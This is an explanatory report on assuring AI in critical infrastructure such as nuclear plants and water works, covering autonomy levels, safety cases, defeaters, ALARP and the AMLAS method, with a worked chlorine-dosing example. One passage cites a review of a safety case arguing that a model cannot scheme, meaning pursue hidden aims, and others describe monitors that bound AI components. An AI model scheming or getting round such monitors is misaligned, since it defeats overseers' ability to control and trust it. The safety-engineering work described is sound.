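# Engineering safety assurance and financial-style audit for AI in critical infrastructure

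## AI in nuclear, water and power plants, and what it means to assure it

Critical infrastructure means the plants and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as nuclear power stations, water treatment works and electricity grids. Their operators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software trained on data rather than programmed with explicit rules. A failure in such a plant can injure people, so someone has to decide when AI is safe enough to use there, and on what evidence. Safety engineers want an argument, backed by evidence, that the plant with the AI in it poses an acceptably low risk, as they would for any hazardous machine. Auditors offer an independent check of the AI and its owner against set criteria, modelled on the yearly audit of a company's accounts.

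Rapid adoption has made the question urgent. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure is taking up AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. A failed AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off power or water, whereas a faulty model at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in, and think problems will cost far more to fix once the technology is embedded.

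Much of the disagreement is about whether to examine the AI component or the whole system. The AI component is the part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The whole system also includes the plant, the conventional controls, and the people and procedures around them. The operating company, which UK nuclear regulators call the "dutyholder", is legally responsible for the plant. The control-room staff run the plant from hour to hour and supervise the AI component.

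### What AI does in these plants today

Infrastructure companies have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, mainly in cyber defence and business tasks, according to a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The newer types are generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agents, which carry out actions at a user's request.

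The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, is the fullest survey of nuclear uses of AI. Many of these uses concern maintenance. A model compares temperatures, flows and vibrations with their normal pattern and warns of a pump or valve that is starting to fail, so staff can repair it when its condition requires rather than at fixed intervals. Other models detect faulty sensors, or combine several kinds of measurement to characterise radioactive material for an inventory. At several plants, AI already helps grade condition reports, the notes staff file when they find something wrong. Operators of boiling water reactors use another model to predict how much moisture the steam will carry out of the reactor, which helps them plan fuel reloads. Most of the proposed applications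 were still pilots when the agency wrote the survey.

Language models have spread fastest. In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which helps plant staff search very large collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). It answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides and technical reports, and retrieves records of how other plants dealt with similar problems. Early users, including Constellation Energy, which has 21 reactors, tried it for six months before the launch, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. By October nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into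 AI* (2026). The same article stresses that people supervise these language models, which are kept well away from running the plant.

Water and power companies have published less. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the introduction to a paper by the trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) writes that AI already helps energy, water and transport systems to forecast demand, detect anomalies and optimise operations. In the paper, techUK also asks government to map where these sectors use AI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that nobody yet has complete information. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a pilot in the British energy sector in which a generative model would classify a company's old records of its equipment and fill gaps in them, partly with synthetic data, but would not control anything.

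On the public record, AI very rarely performs a safety function, meaning an action that prevents or limits an accident, such as shutting down a reactor. Craig Primer, who directs plant modernisation research at the Idaho National Laboratory, compared nuclear AI to a car's collision warning rather than its brakes in Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. That article, from 2024 or earlier, ruled out using AI in safety-related functions for the foreseeable future. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* counts four US reactors with AI in live operation, but the tasks it lists are predictive maintenance, fuel planning and monitoring core temperatures.

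Even so, research is moving towards using AI to control reactors. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that is using AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. This work is at an early stage. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that the first US experiment in adjusting a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, with or without AI, took place only in 2026, at Purdue University.

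A component with no safety function can still affect safety. Inspectors use ultrasound to check for cracks in the openings where metal tubes pass through the steel lid of a pressurised water reactor (EPRI Journal, 2025). The IAEA reports field trials of AI tools that screen such ultrasonic data and flag suspicious regions for an expert, who makes the final decision. But an expert who reviews only the flagged regions will not see a crack that the tool missed.

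### Four levels of autonomy

How much an AI component can do by itself largely determines how hard it is to justify. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a study of this problem from the safety consultancy Adelard. The study, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), distinguishes four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI component does | What the staff do | Example |
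|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts, without suggesting an action | Interpret them and decide | A language model that retrieves plant documents |
| Advice | Suggests an action or points out something unusual | Review the suggestion and actively accept or reject it | Software that highlights a person on a security camera feed |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of narrow scope without prior approval | Keep some oversight and can veto | A controller that sets the flow through one pipe |
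| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems | Have little oversight | A vehicle that plans its own route from its sensor data |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar scale, which the IAEA adopts. It runs from Level 0, with no AI, to Level 4, where the machine decides and no human intervenes.

At the information level, staff can usually check a doubtful fact against another source. Advice is harder to check because nobody can say with much confidence why a trained model gave it. People also rely too heavily on tools that have worked well and ignore tools that have raised too many false alarms. Under limited control, the AI acts without human approval, but its possible outputs are few and simple. An analyst can therefore list the ways they could be wrong (a flow too high or too low), even if nobody can predict when an error will occur.

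With full autonomy, that list cannot be completed. Because no one can tell beforehand which sequences of actions are safe, a safeguard can react only once the plant is in an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to remain limited for now to uses without safety significance, or to settings that physically confine the machine, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends that researchers first develop and try out assurance techniques for levels of autonomy up to limited control.

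### How a trained model differs from written software

In conventional software, a programmer specifies what the computer must do at each step. To train a model, developers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers and let an algorithm change those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. They usually then freeze the model and install it. Some models keep learning in service, but Adelard thinks it is infeasible in most cases to show that every future version would be safe, and it mainly analyses frozen models.

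Nobody can write a full specification for most trained models. Conventional safety software starts from a document that states the correct behaviour for every input, and a failure is any departure from it. If engineers could write such a document for an AI component, they could probably program the behaviour directly and would not need the AI. Instead they write a general requirement, such as "identify people in the image", and the training examples in effect become the rest of the specification, including any gaps and errors they contain. As a result, it can be unclear whether an odd output counts as a failure.

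Reviewers also cannot trace a requirement to specific code in a trained model. In conventional software, they can follow a requirement through the design to particular lines of the program. When a test fails, an engineer can find the faulty lines, correct them and show that the rest still works. A trained model has no line that corresponds to "raise the dose when the water is cloudy", only numbers that jointly produce the output. To correct an error, developers have to change the data or the model and retrain. This alters the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to handle well, so they have to repeat all of the tests.

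Finally, a model's behaviour depends on data. It tends to perform best in conditions that are common in its training data and worse in rare ones, which in a plant are often the dangerous ones. Its performance can also decline even if the model is unchanged. When a sensor ages or the company runs the plant in a new way, the inputs become less like the model's training and test data. Engineers call this data drift. Training on broader data makes a model more resistant to drift but somewhat less accurate under everyday conditions.

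These differences matter because safety engineers are used to quantifying reliability. For a protective system, they estimate the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each tied to a band of tolerable failure rates. Adelard judges that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. But it does not rule out AI at nuclear sites, because a component that sometimes fails may still remove more risk than it adds.

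### A hypothetical example: chlorine dosing

In a hypothetical water treatment works, an AI component sets the chlorine dose from measurements of the water's flow, turbidity (cloudiness) and temperature. Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive, and too much harms the people who drink the water. The operating company trained the model on its own records and froze it before putting it into service. The component has limited control on Adelard's scale.

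Two conventional devices protect against a wrong dose from the AI component. A limiter blocks any dose above a fixed maximum or below a fixed minimum. An independent analyser measures the chlorine in the treated water and raises an alarm in the control room when the reading leaves a set range. Each is a monitor, meaning a separate and usually simpler device that checks or limits the AI component's effect on the plant.

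Suppose a winter storm brings cold, very cloudy water of a kind rarely found in the company's records. The model might then choose a dose that is too low but still above the limiter's minimum, so the limiter would allow that dose. Consumers' safety would then depend on the analyser and on staff responding to its alarm before the water leaves the works.

### Testing, engineering assurance and audit

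Testing means running the AI component and comparing what it does with what it should have done. The company could replay a year of measurements not used in training and count how often the model chose a wrong dose, or it could connect the model to a simulated works. The result holds only for the version tested and for conditions like those in the test data. If the year had no winter storm, even a perfect score is not evidence that the model can handle one. Engineers also cannot safely assume that a model which is right at two neighbouring points is right between them, because a trained model's output can jump unexpectedly.

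Engineering assurance is the wider work of analysis, design and testing that justifies confidence that a system's risks are low enough. It begins with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. At the water works, an engineer would ask what happens if the turbidity sensor sticks, or if the analyser is out of service on the night of the storm, and might add a second analyser. Under UK law, the company would have to reduce each risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Engineers often present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

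In an audit, an independent examiner checks an organisation or system against criteria set beforehand and reports a conclusion. In finance, the company draws up its accounts, and an outside firm checks them against accounting rules and gives an opinion that investors rely on. An auditor at the water works might check whether the company has named someone who answers for the model, whether it repeated its tests after the last retraining, and whether staff acted on past alarms. The auditor must be independent enough of the company to report bad news. Auditors do not normally carry out a new analysis of how the plant could poison its customers, unless the criteria require it.

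### Two traditions under one name

People use "AI assurance" to mean both engineering safety analysis and financial-style audit. Buckley defines it as the way to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", which fits a hazard analysis and an auditor's certificate equally well. Adelard uses it to mean engineering evidence about a particular system in a particular plant. The UK government's plan for an assurance profession leans towards audit, which will probably be the first field to get professional certification because it is relatively mature, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. People can therefore agree that AI in infrastructure needs assurance without agreeing on what the operating company should have to produce. A water company that buys "AI assurance" might receive an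 analysis of how its dosing could fail, or a report on how well it governs its software.

People who use the term "assurance" for AI in these plants hold four different positions. Supporters of engineering assurance hold that the operating company must justify the AI with a safety case before using it. Supporters of audit want independent examiners to check the AI and the company against set criteria and report what they find. Another group of engineers thinks nobody can yet assure the AI component to a high standard, and would put the effort into the monitors, conventional controls and people around it. A fourth group would combine the first two approaches by requiring the company to write a safety case and an independent auditor to examine it.

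## The case for engineering assurance: the safety case

Supporters of engineering assurance judge a model's safety by the system it is part of and the place where that system runs. A trained model for chlorine dosing is a file of numbers that cannot hurt anyone until a company connects it to the pumps that treat people's water. The same model might be harmless at one works and dangerous at another that has a muddier river or no analyser. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they treat safety as a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

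On this view, evidence about an organisation's procedures cannot show that its system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard careful record-keeping, code review and version control as a minimum, much as an aircraft maker expects high-quality metal but does not take it as proof that the aeroplane is safe. By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a design against its safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements themselves or in the hazard analysis behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and the designers had not dealt with that hazard. Checking that the programmers had followed the specification would not have revealed it.

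Adelard gives another reason, specific to AI. Following good practice makes conventional software more trustworthy because each stage of development catches faults from the stage before. Training a model lacks these successive checks, so proof that a developer followed a standard is much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted. Good practice for AI is also unsettled and may soon be out of date. Adelard's support is not wholly independent of Bloomfield's, since he listed the consultancy among his affiliations in 2020.

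The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy reaches a similar position from its work on self-driving vehicles and medical AI. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call for one safety case for the whole system, whether its AI does a single task or is a general-purpose model. They trace the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In each industry, the regulator set the goal and left the operating company to decide how to meet it and justify that decision, because fixed rules tend to lag behind technology.

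### How engineers build the case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment. For an autopilot this covers the aircraft, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail. At the water works it would cover the river, the pumps and the night shift.
2. State what the system must do, in terms of its effect on that environment, such as keeping chlorine in the treated water within a set range.
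3. Analyse the hazards that the system could pose in that environment. Nuclear engineers also choose a "design basis", the worst events that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.
4. Set safety requirements. These limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. They may also demand that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that a system meeting those requirements would deal with every hazard on the list.
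6. Specify how the system will work, including the controls that remove or reduce each hazard.
7. Build the system and gather evidence that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Write the argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the system is safe, and search for reasons why the argument might be wrong.

Engineers repeat this sequence several times because a control can introduce new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must ask what happens when that system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the hardest and the most prone to error. All three depend more on human skill and experience than on tools.

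Work on a safety case starts long before the plant operates. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a case at the design stage to consist largely of intentions and principles, and a case for an operating plant to have full evidence, according to *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors. The company also derives its working rules from the case, including operating limits, maintenance schedules, training and emergency plans. At the water works, an engineer whose argument relied on the analyser would have to add its calibration to the maintenance schedule.

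### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as calculations, experiments, operating records or the results of staff exercises. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually break a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a tree, although ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation.

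A safety case tends to be weakest where it infers a larger claim from smaller ones. An engineer might argue that a works is safe because she has dealt with three hazards, but that follows only if there are no others. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter kind of safety case. They would have her add a "side-claim" that the list is complete and support it with the hazard analysis. They want every step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Where this isn't possible, they say engineers should mark the gap and give it special attention.

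Evidence can also be weaker than it looks. What matters is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, devised by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. The result is near zero for worthless evidence, near one for strong evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

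A pass on a year of records without a storm scores zero as evidence that the dosing model copes with winter storms, because a good model and a bad one are equally likely to pass. If the records held several storms, a good model might pass with a probability of 0.9 and a bad one with a probability of 0.1, and the score would be the difference, 0.8. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby would accept rough judgements of "low", "medium" or "high" for most purposes.

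### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if sound, would undermine a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby take two kinds from philosophy. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the limiter letting through an excessive dose. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that the claim is false. An example is a finding that the company tested an older version of the limiter.

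Some defeaters concern how the smaller claims fit together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer promises to take a misused AI system offline within seven days. The developer supports this promise with three claims about activities that must happen one after another. A reviewer might accept all three claims and still ask about delays between the activities, which could push the total time past seven days.

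*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that engineers have always had such doubts but often deal with them in their heads. Bloomfield and Rushby want each doubt written down. The engineers must then refute it, change the system or the argument to remove it, or knowingly accept it as a remaining risk. The record stays in the case, where a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. For important claims, Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a "counter-case", a full argument that the system is unsafe.

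All this is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting evidence in favour of what one already believes. The risk is serious because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and outside reviewers tend to get involved late. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when its writers have addressed every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The second condition is very demanding because nobody can list doubts that nobody has thought of, so the quality of a case is limited by how well its writers searched for them.

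### How safe is safe enough

No argument can show that a plant has no risk, so engineers need a standard to argue towards. In UK law that standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces it to two questions: what more could the company do, and why should it not do it? A company cannot answer the second question by saying it is short of money, since ONR holds rich and poor companies to the same standard.

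A company has normally done enough if it follows established good practice, such as fitting a kind of valve that everyone else fits. For novel technology, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects the company to compare options, beginning with the safest. AI in a control loop is novel, so a company that installs it will have to do most of this reasoning itself.

Companies sometimes support their reasoning with a cost-benefit analysis, but ONR will not accept one as the whole justification. The law does not define "gross" disproportion in numbers. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, John Locke, a former head of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, suggested that a company should spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For the public, he suggested about twice the benefit where the risk is low and about ten times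 where it is high.

Whether a risk is ALARP is separate from whether society will tolerate it. ONR's numerical targets mark some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. A company can do everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. It can also break the law while running a very small risk, because it has ignored a cheap way to reduce that risk.

Adelard sets out three claims that a company could make about an AI component's failures: the rest of the system can tolerate them, other equipment or people will stop them from causing harm, or they could cause harm but the AI prevents greater harm elsewhere. A company can use different claims for different hazards. Even a component whose failures are harmless needs some justification, because one that failed most of the time would hardly be the best reasonably practicable choice.

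### A safety case for the chlorine works

The hypothetical water works, with illustrative figures, is simple enough to show a whole safety argument. Suppose the operating company's top claim is that, with the AI component setting the chlorine dose, the works supplies safe drinking water from its present river at any flow up to its rated maximum, and the remaining risk is ALARP. This wording limits the case to those conditions, so if the company began to draw from a second river, the claim would no longer cover its operations.

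| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component cannot cause a harmful overdose | The limiter blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, and water dosed at that maximum is still safe to drink | Tests of the limiter with extreme requests; a calculation of chlorine levels at the maximum dose |
| The analyser gives warning of an underdose in time | Water takes 60 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the outlet, and the analyser detects a low dose within 10 | A dye test of the travel time; calibration records; monthly alarm tests |
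| Staff stop the supply before underdosed water leaves the works | They need at most 20 minutes, which leaves 30 to spare | Timed drills without notice, some of them at night |
| The AI component seldom chooses a wrong dose | The works therefore seldom depends on the analyser and the staff | Results on records kept out of training; a trial in which the model only advised and staff set the dose |

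The company also needs a side-claim that the AI component could harm consumers only through too much or too little chlorine, with its hazard analysis as evidence. The first three sub-claims do not depend on how the model works. They rest on Adelard's second kind of claim, that other equipment and people will catch the failure.

A reviewer then raises a defeater: the company has promised safe water, but a normal chlorine reading does not show that the water is safe. Chlorine kills pathogens more slowly in cold water, and particles in cloudy water can shield them from it. In a winter storm, the analyser could show a normal reading while live pathogens flowed towards the outlet, and no alarm would prompt staff to act.

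This is an undercutting defeater. It challenges the inference from a chlorine reading to safe water, not the analyser's accuracy. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the claim about what was measured from the useful claim drawn from it, and they ask for a sound theory connecting the two. Here the theory fails in cold, cloudy water, though it holds in ordinary water. The defeater also weakens the fourth sub-claim, since the model is most likely to choose badly during a storm. The company had treated the analyser as a second line of defence, but a single storm can defeat both lines.

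The company changes the plant, because better wording will not fix this. It installs a conventional switch that closes the river intake when the water becomes too cloudy or too cold, and supplies its customers from a reservoir of treated water until the storm has passed. The company adds a fifth sub-claim to the case, that the works never treats water outside the range in which a normal chlorine reading means safe water. It supports this with laboratory tests of that range, two independent turbidity sensors and regular tests of the switch. A long storm could empty the reservoir, which is a new hazard, so the engineers return to the hazard analysis.

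They still have to show that the remaining risk is ALARP. Suppose a valve that shuts the outlet automatically would cost £500,000 and avert harm worth £5,000 a year, or £100,000 over 20 years. An ordinary investment test would reject the valve because it costs five times its benefit. On Locke's figures, the company should buy it if the risk to the public is high and could decline if the risk is low. The company must also explain why it wants AI for this job. If a conventional controller would dose the water just as safely, the AI component adds a source of error without any safety benefit.

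### What the approach costs

A real safety case is far larger than this. ONR describes a typical one as a hierarchy of documents, with an overall report at the top, reports on each facility below it, and a base of analyses, test data and training records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that cases can become lengthy because they may analyse both the whole system and its components. The company has to keep the case current until it dismantles the plant. ONR expects a full review at least every ten years unless the company can justify a longer gap. An AI component adds to this work because each retraining puts the evidence about the model's behaviour in doubt.

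Expertise may be harder to find than money. The company can hire consultants to write the safety case, but ONR expects the company's own staff to understand the assumptions and be able to act on them. The people who run and maintain the plant must also take part. Few people have all the knowledge required for nuclear AI. When ONR (2026) tried out the regulation of four AI examples from the industry, it brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations for a series of workshops and drew on advice from the medical and automotive industries. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), which tested a language model on finding defeaters, reports that finding them by hand is slow and prone to error. ONR expects companies to disclose any use of AI in preparing a safety case and to check the results.

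Supporters admit that much of this effort has been wasteful. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people see traditional assurance as a brake on innovation, and that it is "often costly and time consuming". They expect stricter reasoning to reduce the volume of evidence, because authors who know exactly what each step needs have less reason to add more just in case. The UK government has similar worries about nuclear regulation in general. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister, lists risk aversion first among three regulatory causes of high cost and delay. The regulator wants safety cases to be practical documents again, and in June 2026 it replaced two older guides to them with a single one, as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) reports.

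Spending on safety cases is less certain to improve safety than the method's long history might suggest. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the idea looked sound, without conclusive evidence that it worked. They also accept that a safety case can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### Four questions for AI developers

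Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* for a November 2024 conference on AI safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies and governments explain how they will manage severe risks from advanced models. The two engineers ask four questions about the frameworks.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the frameworks define the system too narrowly by drawing its boundary tightly around the model. They would include the users, who may put a product to uses its makers never intended, and the service that delivers it. Their example is the faulty security update from the company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024. A wider boundary also gives engineers more places to put protection. If they cannot be sure of one component, they can add another to compensate for it. None of the frameworks Bloomfield and Rushby had examined by then mentioned this. They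 relied instead on trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

How safe a system has to be is partly a political question, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People accept some dangers much more readily than others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. They also criticise the frameworks for concentrating on catastrophes caused by malicious users. They would have developers analyse a range of ordinary applications too, because a minor fault can become intolerable when millions of people encounter it every day.

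Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that the methods that produce good everyday software are not enough for critical uses, even when applied with more effort. Some aircraft functions, for example, must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Engineers meet such requirements by understanding how a component works in every circumstance, which they can seldom do for one built by machine learning. Testing alone cannot give very high confidence either. Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a monitor, which they call a guard. A second AI model, developed separately, would probably make the system safer too, but nobody could say by how much, because the two models might fail on the same inputs.

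They use the sceptical kind of safety case described above to judge how much to trust the system. They separate how often the system will fail dangerously from how sure the assessors are of that figure. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. The confidence required depends on the decision as well as the system. A company that could spot a bad decision early and reverse it needs less confidence than one that could not.

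### Can anyone bound an open-ended system?

The most awkward objection is that the method needs a definite system in a definite setting, and some AI has neither. The developer of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products, does not know where it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the first five of their eight steps difficult, and that machine learning makes the next two difficult. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that traditional safety-case reasoning is insufficient on its own for AI. A model's behaviour depends closely on the instructions and information around it, so changing these can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.

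Supporters reply that the operating company needs to justify only one use in one plant, not every possible use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has drifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and want it to return. A model that nobody could approve for all purposes might still be acceptable for finding documents in a records room. Habli and colleagues make a related point about dangerous capabilities. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon harms people only through someone with the intent and materials, so an argument about the model alone leaves out much of the risk.

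Engineers can also set limits on a system from outside it. A nuclear protection system monitors a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and acts when they leave the region known to be safe. It does not need a detailed model of the reactor core, and it works the same way whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI component caused the deviation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI in critical infrastructure, similarly recommends that, for dangerous or irreversible actions, the AI's authority be limited, observable and reversible by default, with people able to take over.

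The company has to write these limits into the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of its own. The review applies the norms of older safety industries. A case should describe the model, the tools it can use and the setting in which it will run, because otherwise nobody can tell what the case covers. It should also state when it stops being valid, for example after a change of model version. If a company cannot describe an AI component this way, supporters of engineering assurance would see that as a reason to narrow the component's role.

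The reply works well where an unsafe state is easy to measure and there is time to act, as at the water works. It is much weaker for a language model that advises control-room staff during an emergency. The model could produce almost any sentence, and no simple device can distinguish a correct diagnosis from a plausible wrong one. The safety case would depend on the staff noticing the error under pressure, and the company would need evidence that they can do this.

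## Methods and standards for assuring machine-learned components

Engineers who write a safety case for AI have to justify the trained model itself. At the hypothetical water works, they must show that the AI component seldom chooses a wrong chlorine dose, and they cannot do so by reading the model's learned parameters. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for this, developed at the University of York. The stages run alongside the development of the model. In each one, engineers produce requirements, data or test results and use them to write part of the safety argument.

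AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It covers only the AI component, so engineers must take the acceptable level of risk from elsewhere, such as existing standards or the performance of a system already in use. Hawkins and colleagues mark every essential step with the word "shall", and a company that skips one has not followed the method. Following it takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector used in a car's emergency braking, reports that AMLAS yields 34 items of evidence.

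### Turning a plant hazard into a requirement for the model

In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the AI component must do to keep the plant safe. They need descriptions of the plant, its surroundings and the component's role, and a hazard analysis that identifies specific ways the component's output could contribute to harm. From these they write safety requirements that do not mention machine learning. For the water works, one requirement might be that the component must request enough chlorine to disinfect the water whenever the river intake is open. The requirement can be less strict if other equipment or staff would catch an error, though engineers must allow for people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A company fails at this stage if it cannot connect the model's possible errors to hazards at the plant.

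From then on, Hawkins and colleagues assume that these requirements are correct and leave the evidence of their correctness to the safety case for the whole system. This is a large assumption if, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, the fatal mistakes in modern aircraft were in the requirements or the hazard analysis behind them.

In the requirements stage, engineers turn each plant requirement into something they can measure in a model. Suppose a self-driving car must identify pedestrians in their correct positions when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The model might then have to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place each one within five pixels of their true position. Engineers must always set requirements for performance and for robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs somewhat different from its training data.

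A general accuracy score is not enough, because some errors are much worse than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70. If storms made up 1% of the water works' records, a model that got every storm wrong and everything else right would be 99% accurate. The company therefore needs a separate requirement for cold, cloudy water. It must also check, usually by expert review or simulation, that a model meeting all the requirements would keep the plant safe. If a simulated plant using such a model still supplied unsafe water, the requirements would be inadequate.

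### Data, training and verification

Since data largely determine what a model does, AMLAS has a separate stage for them. The data must be relevant to the plant, cover the full range of conditions, have accurate labels and be suitably balanced between different kinds of case. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6% of its training records, although doctors would use it for women too. Better labels improved another model, for reading eye scans, which made 30% fewer errors after three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

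Coverage is difficult because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. A model that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction faces 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data, but engineers must find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. The water works would find a gap in its data for cold, very cloudy water and could not justify it, because consumers are most at risk in those conditions. It could add simulated storms, but it would then have to show that the differences from real storms did not matter. Adelard doubts that a model trained only on simulations can earn much confidence. It suggests giving dangerous events more than their natural share of the data, so that a leak detector, for example, sees many kinds of leak.

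Engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. Once the developers think a model is ready for release, other people test it on verification data chosen to try to make it fail. The testers keep this data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise retrain the model to handle the specific examples it got wrong without fixing the underlying weakness.

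In the model learning stage, developers record their main decisions, the reasons for them and the results of their own tests. If no candidate meets the safety requirements, they must return to the data or the requirements. Habli and colleagues describe a model for treating sepsis that changed considerably at this stage. It recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient. In 2,160 cases, the model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute 35% of the time, whereas clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. The developers gave the model information about changes in dose and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

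λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the change from the previous dose and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and rises steadily above that. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8% of cases. Engineers can therefore use a hazard to shape training directly. But 8% is more than double the clinicians' rate, so the hospital would need another safeguard or a reason to accept the difference.

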